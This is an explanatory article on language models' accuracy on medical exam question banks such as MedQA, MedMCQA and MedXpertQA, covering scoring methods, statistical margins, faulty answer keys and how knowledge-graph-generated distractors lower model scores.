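# How accurate language models are on medical exam questions, and what harder answer options show about their competence

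## What are the medical question banks, and how is a score on them worked out?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Researchers have mostly tested these models' medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions like those in doctors' exams, because thousands of these questions exist, each has an official answer, and a computer can mark them in minutes. The best models now answer more than 95% of the questions in the most widely used collection correctly, and people often cite this figure as evidence of clinical knowledge. Some researchers doubt that interpretation and have altered the questions in various ways, which usually lowers accuracy. The value of either result as evidence depends on where the questions come from and how they are marked.

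An exam question together with its answer options makes one item. The text before the options is the stem, often a short patient case. The option that the exam's answer key counts as correct is the keyed answer, and the wrong options are distractors. Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly. Here, in paraphrase, is an item from the collection called MedQA:

- Stem: A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. On a recent trip he had unprotected sex with a woman he had just met. He has no sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells but grows no bacteria in culture. What is the most likely cause?
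- Keyed answer: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium.
- Distractors: systemic lupus erythematosus (an autoimmune disease), *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, and *Treponema pallidum* (the bacterium that causes syphilis).

Someone with modest medical knowledge can rule out most of these distractors. The question would be harder if the options included gonorrhoea, another common cause of such symptoms.

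### Where the questions come from

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. Its English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 1,273 of which form the test set. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, attribute the questions to the National Board of Medical Examiners, which is responsible for the USMLE. Jin and colleagues instead list three exam-preparation websites as their sources: Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. Because the questions are a mix of real and mock ones, a MedQA score is not a score on the licensing exam itself.

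Nearly all the items are patient cases. In a sample of 100, Jin and colleagues found 98 that described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a test or a mechanism. The other two asked for a single fact. The USMLE has three steps. The first mainly tests textbook knowledge, and the later two mainly test applying it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 679 Step 1 items and 594 Step 2 or 3 items in the test set. Six of the seven models tested did about equally well on both parts.

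MedQA comes in two versions, one with five options per question and one with four. Jin and colleagues made the four-option version by deleting one wrong option at random from each question, out of concern for copyright. In tests by Chen and colleagues using the same prompt, GPT-4 scored 78.6% on four options and 74.2% on five. Random deletion will sometimes remove the most tempting wrong option, so some four-option questions are easier than their writers intended.

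*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 four-option questions across 21 subjects. They come from mock tests and two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. The questions are also quite different in style, averaging only about 13 words, and most ask for recall without any patient case. The answers to the 6,150 test questions, which come from AIIMS PG, are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set of 4,183 NEET PG questions. Pal and colleagues put the average mark of the exams' merit candidates at 90%, while their own best model in 2022 reached 47%.

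A third standard source is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general test of 57 subjects that students compiled from freely available online material. Six of its subjects make up the medical subset: clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine. Some of this material is undergraduate biology rather than medicine. Griot and colleagues describe the subset as 1,089 test items with four options each, a mix of patient cases and recall questions.

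As scores on these three sets rose, researchers looked for harder material in medical journals. Chen and colleagues collected 1,524 cases published between 2013 and 2023 in the Clinical Challenge feature of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). Each case describes a real patient and was chosen because it was difficult or unusual. The question asks for the diagnosis or the next step and gives four options. The cases average 371 words and symbols, compared with 137 for a MedQA item. The originals often rely on photographs or scans, which Chen and colleagues left out so that text-only models could be tested. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from missing evidence.

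The same team built a smaller set, Medbullets, from 308 practice questions that the site of that name posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023. These are Step 2 and 3 questions with five options, and there is also a four-option version. None of them appears in MedQA, although MedQA drew on the same publisher. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that Xie and colleagues (2024) took questions from *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *The Lancet*, and use both sets in their own experiments.

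MedXpertQA differs from all of these because its makers chose questions that are hard for AI models. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) began with 26,675 text-only questions from US licensing exams, 17 specialty board exams and textbooks. They discarded questions that human test-takers found easy, and every question that any one of their basic models answered correctly in all four attempts. Two language models then reworded the remaining questions and wrote new distractors to bring each question to ten options, and licensed physicians reviewed the result. The text subset has 2,450 test items, and a second subset uses images. A low score on MedXpertQA is partly a product of this selection. It shows how a model does on questions that earlier models could not answer reliably, not what share of specialist questions in general it can answer.

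The table gives the size and make-up of the six sets with a fixed count. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

| Question bank | Items scored | Options | Chance level | Typical item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 1,273 | 4 or 5 | 25% or 20% | Patient case |
| MedMCQA (validation set) | 4,183 | 4 | 25% | Short recall question |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 1,089 | 4 | 25% | Cases and recall |
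| Medbullets | 308 | 4 or 5 | 25% or 20% | Patient case |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 1,524 | 4 | 25% | Long, unusual real case |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 2,450 | 10 | 10% | Hard licensing or specialist question |

Some items in these banks are faulty. For *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a practising physician read samples from several sets. The physician found MedQA items that refer to a missing photograph or heart tracing, and a MedMCQA item that asks for the concentration of an eye drug but offers four numbers without units. Because of such faults, even a perfectly competent doctor would score 100% only by luck. The review gives examples but no error rate, so it can't be used to calculate the highest score such a doctor could be expected to get.

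### From a reply to a mark

The model is usually given the question and its lettered options, with an instruction either to answer with a letter straight away or to reason step by step first. Chen and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning about every option, then gave that text back to it and asked for a final choice. This raised GPT-4's score on four-option MedQA from 78.6% to 82.6%. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ by several points because of the prompt alone.

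A program then has to find the choice in the reply. This is easy when the reply is a single letter, such as C, but often it isn't, and a correct answer in an unexpected form can be marked wrong. Warner and colleagues, who ran 61 models on 30 medical test sets, saw this in their first trials, where even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. If a model chooses correctly on 95 of 100 items but the program cannot read three of those correct replies, the published accuracy is 92%, three points lower for reasons unrelated to medicine.

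To miss fewer correct answers, the grading program accepts an option's letter, its exact text, or both. It ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, looks for phrases such as "the answer is", and tries not to read "not C" as choosing C. It still misses some correct answers in the middle of a paragraph. When a model gives the wrong letter followed by the right text, the program marks the reply wrong, which is a defensible convention.

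These failures are more common in some kinds of model than in others. Open-weight models, such as those in the Qwen3 family, are ones whose parameters anyone can download and run. Medically tuned models, such as MedGemma (built on Google's Gemma 3), are general models with further training on medical text or questions. Warner and colleagues found that small models and medically tuned ones failed to follow the formatting instructions more often than large general models did, so a strict grader would understate their accuracy more. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they can also fail by reaching the length limit before they finish. One of them, MiroThinker 1.5, did so in 13% of its replies.

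Researchers can also score a model without reading its replies. They compute the probability that the model assigns to each option as the continuation of the prompt, and count the most probable option as its choice. Griot and colleagues scored models this way. Every item then yields a choice and there are no formatting errors, but the model cannot reason before choosing, so these scores are not directly comparable with scores from written replies.

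### The arithmetic of a score

Some correct answers are lucky guesses, and luck helps more when there are fewer options. The standard correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and picks at random among all *m* options on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*,

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 85% with four options becomes (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75, or 80%. With ten options, 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 22%. When MedQA came out in 2020, the best result on its English questions was 36.7%, which falls to under 16% after the correction. The formula also shows how much accuracy should fall from adding options alone. A model that can answer 80% of the questions and picks at random on the rest would score 85% with four options and 82% with ten, because fewer of its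 random picks would be correct.

Neither people nor models guess blindly, so the correction's assumption that they do is crude. A model that knows 60% of the answers and can narrow every other item to two options scores 80%, which the formula corrects to 73%, still well above the 60% it knows. The corrected figure is best read as accuracy on a scale where chance is zero, and only loosely as the share of answers known.

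A score also has sampling error, since the items are a sample of the questions an examiner could have asked. For accuracy *a* on *n* items, the standard error is the square root of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. The usual 95% margin, which Griot and colleagues also use, is 1.96 times that. At 95% accuracy on the 1,273 items of MedQA, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so a score of 95.5% is not clear evidence that a model is better than one scoring 95%. The margin is larger on small sets, at about 7 points for 90% accuracy on 68 items. The approximation is unreliable close to 100%, where it gives a margin of zero to any model that makes no mistakes, however few items it has answered.

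When a model is tested on an original question set and an altered version, the same items usually appear in both, so the margin of error on the change in accuracy depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. Suppose accuracy on 100 items drops from 90% to 84%. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the margin is about 5 points, and the drop is probably real. If 16 went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the margin is about 10 points, and the drop could be noise. Published tables seldom report how many answers changed in each direction.

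The margin covers only variation from the choice of questions. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice sets three times, twice with the options shuffled. On one set of 100 questions, Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 points, but its repeated runs with the options in a fixed order differed by only 2. A score from one run with one option order can therefore be misleading on a small set, even for a leading model.

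A fall in accuracy can be given in percentage points, which is the difference between the two scores, or as a relative change, which is that difference divided by the starting score. When Yang and colleagues replaced the distractors in six question sets, the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 71.5% to 61.2%, and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 47.8% to 36.4%. The losses are close in percentage points, 10.4 and 11.3, but the relative falls are 14.5% and 23.7%, so the smaller model lost a much larger share of its original accuracy. The text of the paper gives the relative falls as 12% and 20%, which does not match its own table. Counting errors also helps when accuracy is high. A fall from 95% to 90% is 5 percentage points and a relative fall of 5.3%, but the number of wrong answers doubles.

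## How accurate are current models on these questions?

MedQA scores rose fastest between 2022 and 2023. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) lists the earlier results beside its own. In 2022, the best model specially trained on medical exam questions scored 50.3%, below the human pass mark of 60%. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code, just reached the pass mark that year, scoring 60.2% after researchers put five worked examples in its prompt. A year later, GPT-4 scored 86.1% and Med-PaLM 2, Google's medically tuned model, scored 86.5%. Human experts scored 87% in the same list.

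These older scores also depend on the prompt, and GPT-4's 86.1% is a few points above the best score Chen and colleagues got from the same model.

### The top of the MedQA table

In 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI stopped running MedQA on new models because the test was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for it to separate them. On Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard for 16 April 2026, OpenAI's o1 ranks first with 96.52%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.37%. No newer model on the leaderboard scores higher than o1, which dates from 2024.

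Differences this small could easily arise by chance. The test uses 2,000 questions, so 0.14 percentage points is about three questions. Suppose o1 and GPT-5.1 had disagreed on nine questions, with o1 right on six and GPT-5.1 right on three. Nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time. The 95% margin of error on each score is about 0.8 points, and the first 11 models all lie within 0.8 points of one another.

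The figures are also hard to compare with other MedQA scores. The official test set has only 1,273 questions, so at least 727 of the 2,000 must come from the parts of MedQA that its makers released for training and tuning models. The scores also can't come from a single pass through the questions, because that would give scores in steps of 0.05 points, and 96.52% is not one of those steps. Vals AI also asked each question with racial stereotypes added to the patient's description, and the published scores may be averages over those versions.

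The test still separates models below the top of the list. Vals AI said it stopped because almost all recent models score over 95%, but only 13 of the 95 on its list do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 92.1% and GPT-5.2 scores 94.1%, two points below the older GPT-5.1. Some models are listed both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the benefit of reasoning varies widely. Grok 4 Fast scores 92.1% with it and 75.4% without it, while Claude Opus 4.5 gains less than three points and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash gains nothing.

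A few of the low scores are poor measures of medical knowledge. Cohere's Command R+ scored 2.65%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, and Vals AI reports that it often left out the letter of its choice. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3%, but Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 89.9% for the same model on the official test set. That 47-point gap is too large to be explained by any plausible difference between the two samples of questions. The cause is probably the prompt, how the model was hosted or how its replies were read.

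### Newer models and other question banks

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the most recent broad comparison, in September 2026. They tested 14 models on the full MedQA test set, 1,000 questions from the MedMCQA validation set and 303 Medbullets questions, all with four options. The table shows some of their results, along with the older and human figures they list.

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | Medbullets |
|---|---|---|---|
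| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.1% | 73.7% | – |
| Human experts | 87.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Human pass mark | 60.0% | 50.0% | – |

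The 95% margin of error for the leading models is a little over one percentage point on MedQA, about two on MedMCQA and between three and four on Medbullets. The scores of the first three models in the table are therefore too close to rank on any of the tests.

The best models score nearly 8 points above the expert figure on MedQA and 6 points below the one on MedMCQA. Both comparisons are rough. The 90% for MedMCQA matches the average mark that Pal and colleagues gave for the exam's merit candidates, who are the top scorers on an entrance exam, not a sample of practising specialists. Medbullets has no published human score.

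Every model did worse on Medbullets than on MedQA, although both consist largely of patient cases in the style of the US licensing exam. Across six developers, scores fell by an average of 7.7 points for the larger model and 12.3 points for the smaller one, so model size matters more on the harder set. This is relevant to hospitals that must keep patient data on their own computers, since small open-weight models are the easiest to run there. Qwen 3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trails Qwen 3.7 Plus by under 3 points on MedQA but by more than 10 on Medbullets. The choice among small models matters even more, because Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as Qwen 3.5 9B but scores 24 points lower on MedQA.

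### Medmarks

Medmarks (Warner and colleagues, May 2026) is the widest comparison of models, though its line-up is older. Some of its 30 test sets have answers that a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions and clinical calculations. Others ask for free text, such as a treatment plan, and a language model (an "LLM judge") grades the answers. The team ran all 61 models on the checkable tests, in 71 configurations because some models were tested with different amounts of reasoning or with compressed parameters. They ran only 12 of these configurations on the free-text tests.

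Average accuracy across the 61 models was 78.4% on MedQA, 65.6% on MedMCQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA. These averages are much lower than the scores in the table above because many of the models are small.

To compare models across tests that use different scales, Warner and colleagues use a win rate. On each test set *d*, a model earns 1 for every other model that it outscores, 0.5 for every tie and 0 for every defeat, and the average of these is its win rate *w* on that set. The overall figure is then

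*W* = Σ log(*N*) · *w* / Σ log(*N*),

where the sums run over the test sets and *N* is the number of items in each. The logarithm gives large sets more weight without letting them dominate. A win rate of 0.66 does not mean 66% of answers correct, and it would change if the team added or dropped other models.

On the checkable tests, the win rate rises with model size. It averages 0.37 for models under 7 billion parameters, 0.46 for those from 7 to 19 billion, 0.50 for those from 20 to 40 billion, and 0.55 for larger ones that still run on a single server. The five proprietary models average about 0.64. Several of the exceptions come from the Qwen3 family. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning beats the average for the next size class.

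Proprietary models took the first five places, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.663. The best open-weight model, GLM 4.7, scored 0.620, just below fifth-placed GPT-5.2 at 0.624, but it used about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) per question, while GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500. On the free-text tests, GPT-5.2 came first and the open-weight Baichuan M3 third, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview dropped to eighth of the 12 models.

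Warner and colleagues also compared medically tuned models with the general models they were built on. MedGemma 4B had a win rate of 0.378, compared with 0.321 for Gemma 3 4B, and MedGemma 27B had 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B. The gain is less clear for AntAngelMed over its base model, Ling Flash 2.0, because the paper's text gives win rates of 0.552 and 0.517, but one of its tables gives 0.489 and 0.487, which are almost the same. Baichuan M3 did slightly worse than its general base model on the checkable tests and better on the free-text ones.

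Medical tuning seems to help a given model, especially a small one, but a newer general model can do as well or better. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with no medical tuning, had a win rate of 0.489, well above MedGemma 4B's and almost equal to MedGemma 27B's. In the table above, MedGemma 27B and the general-purpose Qwen 3.5 9B are also level on MedQA.

### Is MedXpertQA still unsolved?

Warner and colleagues describe expert-level tests like MedXpertQA as largely unsolved, which was a fair description of their results. Even their larger open-weight models averaged only about 29% on MedXpertQA, and the group average was 24%, or 15% after correcting for guessing among ten options.

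The best models now score much higher. The website LLM Stats, which collects scores that developers report for their own models, lists 78.4% for Meta's Muse Spark, 67.3% for the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 62.4% for the 27-billion version. These scores are only roughly comparable with those in Medmarks, because the site does not separate text questions from questions with images. But the 27-billion-parameter model scores more than 30 points above the earlier average for larger models, and the mix of questions alone can't explain a gap that wide. The test was built from questions that earlier models got wrong, so scores rise as new models arrive.

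MedXpertQA remains much harder than MedQA, even for recent systems. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that return a probability for each option at once, without writing out their reasoning. It scored them by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when a model's probabilities perfectly separate right options from wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions reached 0.98 on MedQA, 0.92 on MedMCQA and 0.76 on the text questions of MedXpertQA. These scores are not accuracies, and models that reason first would probably do better, but the order of difficulty is the same as in Medmarks.

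Developers have moved towards harder tests in their announcements. Meta's evaluation notes for Muse Spark include MedXpertQA and HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 health conversations that an LLM judge marks. When the model launched in April, Fortune (2026) highlighted one health result, its 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, which was the highest score in the comparison. Because Vals AI no longer tests new releases and developers feature other tests, MedQA figures for the newest models increasingly come from academic teams, who often test a developer's cheaper models.

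### National exams and case challenges

Official exams have an advantage over the question banks because they are new each year and people take them under known conditions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 793 questions from the Japanese licensing exams of 2019 and 2025, including 203 with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% correctly, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok 4 95.6%, differences small enough to be due to chance. All four would have passed both exams. About 90% of Japanese medical students pass the exam each year. The Japanese government released the 2025 questions after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data, and the models did about as well on them as on the 2019 questions.

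A Japanese exam-preparation school publishes how many students get each question right, which allows a closer comparison with people. On the 133 questions that fewer than 70% of students answered correctly, the models scored between 87% and 93%. On the 437 questions that at least 90% of students answered correctly, they scored about 98%. The models also did worse on the questions that were harder for students, but their scores fell much less. Each model missed between 7 and 11 of the easy questions.

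Liu and colleagues also overstate the models' accuracy on general knowledge. They report about 99% and conclude that the errors cluster in questions about patients, but their combined percentages use a total of 293 general questions when the two exams contain 300. GPT-5 answered 290 of the 300 correctly, which is 96.7% rather than 99.0%, and 474 of the 493 clinical questions, or 96.1%. With the right totals, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better on the clinical questions than on the general ones, and only Grok 4 did noticeably worse on the clinical ones.

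*Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (2026) reports results for ten models, each run five times on the 99 valid questions of ENAMED, Brazil's national exam for assessing medical education. Charcot, a medical system built for Brazilian Portuguese, averaged 97.0%, GPT-5 94.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 91.9%. The oldest and cheapest models did much worse, with GPT-4o-mini at 73.7%. A second group of seven small or open-weight models scored between 47.5% and 82.2%. The paper gives no scores for human candidates. Its confidence intervals reflect only the tiny variation between runs. With 99 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 3 points for Charcot and 5 for GPT-5, so Charcot's lead of under 3 points is weak evidence that a specialised system is better. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large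 Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) report scores in the same range on Spain's 2026 specialty-access exams, with a best result of 94.8%.

Case challenges are harder for people than most exam questions because editors choose cases that are instructive or unusual. The medical website Medscape publishes such cases and shows how its readers voted. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 1,426 of these questions in *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*. GPT-4o and o1 also received any images they could process. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60.6%, GPT-4 Turbo 82.1%, GPT-4o 88.4% and o1 94.3%. The readers' most popular answer was right 85.0% of the time.

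That human figure is a demanding comparison, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes and usually beats the average voter. But the readers were unsupervised, and a casual vote on a website may not reflect a clinician's best effort. o1's lead over the readers was largest on diagnosis questions (92.6% against 78.1%) and smaller on treatment questions (94.8% against 90.5%). In paediatrics, the readers matched o1. Both o1 and GPT-4o did about as well on the 207 questions Medscape published after the models' training data ended as on the earlier ones.

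Accuracy can be much lower in languages that have less medical text online than Japanese and Portuguese do. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues gave their four models the 1,089 medical questions of MMLU in seven languages. Accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower in German than in English, and 20 to 39 points lower in Yoruba, a West African language. Clef-flash dropped the most, from 93% in English to 54% in Yoruba. A stronger model loses less. On one question set in *HealMed* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% in English and 83% in Zulu. Scores on that set move in steps of 1.33 points, which suggests only 75 questions per language and a margin of error of 8 or 9 points on the Zulu result.

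### How faulty items limit the scores

When accuracy passes 95%, the remaining errors may be the fault of the test. Suppose that a share *f* of the items is faulty, and that a perfectly competent doctor happens to match the answer key on a share *g* of those. The highest score that the doctor can expect is

1 − *f*(1 − *g*).

If 4% of items were faulty and the doctor matched the answer key on a quarter of those, the ceiling would be 97%. A model scoring 96.5% would have almost no room to improve, and one scoring 98% would have got part of its score from luck or from having seen the answer key.

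The size of *f* for MedQA is uncertain. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for items that all 12 models in their main comparison got wrong. They found 12 in MedQA (0.9%), 48 among the 1,000 from MedMCQA (4.8%) and 5 in Medbullets (1.7%). They also tested PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, where all the models missed 42 of 500 items (8.4%). On 94 of these 107 items, at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the keyed one. Some of the MedMCQA items had garbled options, and several of the PubMedQA disputes were about whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". The best PubMedQA score has barely risen since 2023, from 81.2% to 81.6%, and disputed keys are one likely reason.

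Nananukul and Kejriwal infer from these items that the highest attainable score across the four sets is about 3.5 points below 100%. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 107 items may be hard rather than faulty. It could also be lower, because the search drops an item if even one model matches the key, and so would miss many faulty items. If an item depends on a missing photograph and 12 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss the key is only 3%. Warner and colleagues' physician found MedQA items that depend on missing images like this.

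In a second check, Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the answer keys of the 107 items and of 445 more on which the four leading models disagreed. It judged 65 keys in the first group and 60 in the second to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. These 125 items are 4.1% of all 3,076 questions, but the review covered fewer than a fifth of the questions. No clinician confirmed the verdicts, and the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the models it is checking. Removing the 125 items left the ranking of the 12 models unchanged, so faulty items limit the scores much more than they affect the ranking. For MMLU as a whole, Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.5% of questions contain errors.

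On question 77 of the Brazilian exam, all ten models in the main group gave the same answer, which was wrong according to the preliminary key. The exam authority later changed the key to the models' answer. The Brazilian study used the preliminary key, so each of its ten main scores is about one point too low. But on eight other questions, at least three models consistently gave the same wrong answer, and the authority did not change those keys. Agreement among models is therefore a good reason to recheck a key, but weak evidence that the key is wrong.

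In September 2026, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for clinicians, announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If the company used the test set as published, Darwin must have chosen the official answer even on the questions where that answer is wrong or an image is missing. If the company corrected or removed those questions first, Darwin's score can't be compared with other models' scores on this test. Either way, the last few points up to 100% are weak evidence of more medical knowledge.

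## What happens when the wrong answers are made more tempting?

Accuracy usually falls by much more than the few points that separate the leading models. Yang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers in six question banks with more tempting ones, kept every question and the answer marked correct, and tested six models. On five of the banks, every model lost between 8 and 20 percentage points. On the sixth, MedXpertQA, every model's score went up, possibly because the number of options changed.

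Distractors matter because a model can reach the keyed answer without knowing it. In the MedQA item about the man with pain on urinating, a model that had never connected chlamydia with such symptoms could still reject lupus and tuberculosis. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, give a simple formula for this. When a model's reasoning is flawed, the probability that it picks the keyed answer anyway is

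(1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of options and *λ* is the weight of random guessing. The term *s* is the model's preference for the keyed answer in spite of its bad reasoning, and it is high when the distractors are easy to reject. Suppose that *λ* is 0.4, *s* is 0.5 and there are four options. The model then lands on the keyed answer 40% of the time. Six more distractors, no more tempting than the first three, would bring that down to 34%. Keeping four options but making the distractors tempting enough to cut *s* to 0.2 would bring it down to 22%.

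### Writing distractors from a knowledge graph

Yang and colleagues took their wrong answers from a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts. Its nodes are things such as diseases, drugs and body parts, and its links are the relationships between them. Their graph, PrimeKG, combines 20 biomedical resources and covers 17,080 diseases and about 4 million relationships. The idea is to find things that are closely related to the patient's case but are not the answer, and to build distractors from them. The method has four steps:

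1. **Extract the entities.** The language model DeepSeek V3 reads the question and the keyed answer and lists the medical entities in each, sorted into ten types such as disease, drug and anatomy.
2. **Find them in the graph.** A program looks for a node with exactly the same name. If there is none, it uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and takes the most similar node if the similarity is above 0.85. If no node passes, DeepSeek V3 picks one of the ten most similar nodes or rejects them all.
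3. **Walk outward.** Starting from each entity in the question, the program follows links through the graph and never steps on a node that belongs to the answer.
4. **Write the distractors.** DeepSeek V3 receives the question, the keyed answer and the paths from step 3, and writes new wrong options.

A node in a large graph can have a great many neighbours, so the program needs a way to choose among them in step 3. It embeds the question and the keyed answer together as one vector **z**, and scores each neighbour *v* by cosine similarity:

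sim(*v*) = φ(*v*) · **z** / (‖φ(*v*)‖ ‖**z**‖),

where φ(*v*) is the neighbour's own embedding. It keeps the *k* neighbours with the highest scores and repeats the process for *n* steps, which gives up to *kⁿ* paths from each starting point. With *k* = 3 and *n* = 2, that is nine paths. Because **z** includes the answer, the walk is drawn towards the answer's surroundings even though the answer itself is off limits.

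One item in the paper, about a 72-year-old farmer with high blood pressure and obesity, shows the first step. He takes lisinopril and metoprolol, and at a check-up the doctor hears a murmur after the second heart sound at the left edge of the breastbone. The question asks what else the doctor might find, and the keyed answer is a murmur over the femoral artery, in the groin. (The first murmur suggests a leaking aortic valve, which can also cause the second.) From the question, the model extracts the two diseases, the two drugs, "murmur after S2", the left sternal border, and the upper and lower extremities. From the answer, it extracts the femoral artery and "murmur".

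The published example ends with these lists. A walk could then go from "murmur after S2" to mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a different heart valve that also causes a murmur at that point in the heartbeat. Mitral stenosis often makes the first heart sound loud, so "a loud first heart sound" would be a good distractor. It fits a patient with this kind of murmur, but the doctor heard the murmur in a place that points to the aortic valve.

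The same item shows how the method can go wrong. A leaking aortic valve can also make the head bob in time with the pulse, so "head bobbing" would be a correct answer. The walk could still reach it, because it avoids only the nodes for the femoral artery and for murmur. The only remaining safeguard is the prompt in step 4, which tells DeepSeek V3 to leave out anything that someone could read as even partly correct.

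### What happened to the scores

Yang and colleagues ran each model three times on the original options, on distractors that DeepSeek V3 wrote without the graph ("model-written" in the table), and on the graph-guided ones. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on four of the six banks.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
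| MedQA, original | 88.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 71.4 | 60.1 |
| MedQA, model-written | 69.8 | 65.2 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 46.0 |
| MedQA, graph-guided | 74.4 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 44.9 |
| MedMCQA, original | 78.7 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 69.8 | 61.8 | 56.5 |
| MedMCQA, model-written | 72.3 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 58.3 | 51.2 |
| MedMCQA, graph-guided | 67.4 | 66.2 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 54.1 | 45.2 |
| NEJM, original | 81.2 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
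| NEJM, model-written | 67.0 | 61.4 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 43.3 |
| NEJM, graph-guided | 65.6 | 59.3 | 53.9 | 50.0 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| MedXpertQA, original | 30.0 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| MedXpertQA, model-written | 45.9 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 24.2 |
| MedXpertQA, graph-guided | 36.8 | 30.1 | 28.5 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 14.4 |

Every model scored 14 or 15 points lower on MedQA with graph-guided distractors, although their original scores ranged from 60% to 89%. These losses are far larger than the margin of error on the official test set, which is two or three points. The strongest models had the largest proportional increases in errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate more than doubled, from 11% to 26%, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 40% to 55%. Losses were larger on the NEJM questions (16 to 20 points) and smaller on MedMCQA (8 to 13), perhaps because it is harder to create tempting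 wrong answers for short recall questions.

The six models rank in the same order by average score under all three kinds of options. The gaps between them also stayed about the same size on MedQA. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 6.2 points with the original options and by 6.7 with the graph-guided ones. The new distractors did little to separate these six models, but they lowered the group's scores, which leaves room to measure better models.

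DeepSeek V3 wrote every distractor in the altered sets, and the prompt required it to justify why each one was wrong. Yet when it later took the graph-guided MedQA test without the answer key, it missed 30% of the questions. Either it could explain why a distractor was wrong only when given the correct answer, or some of its distractors were not really wrong.

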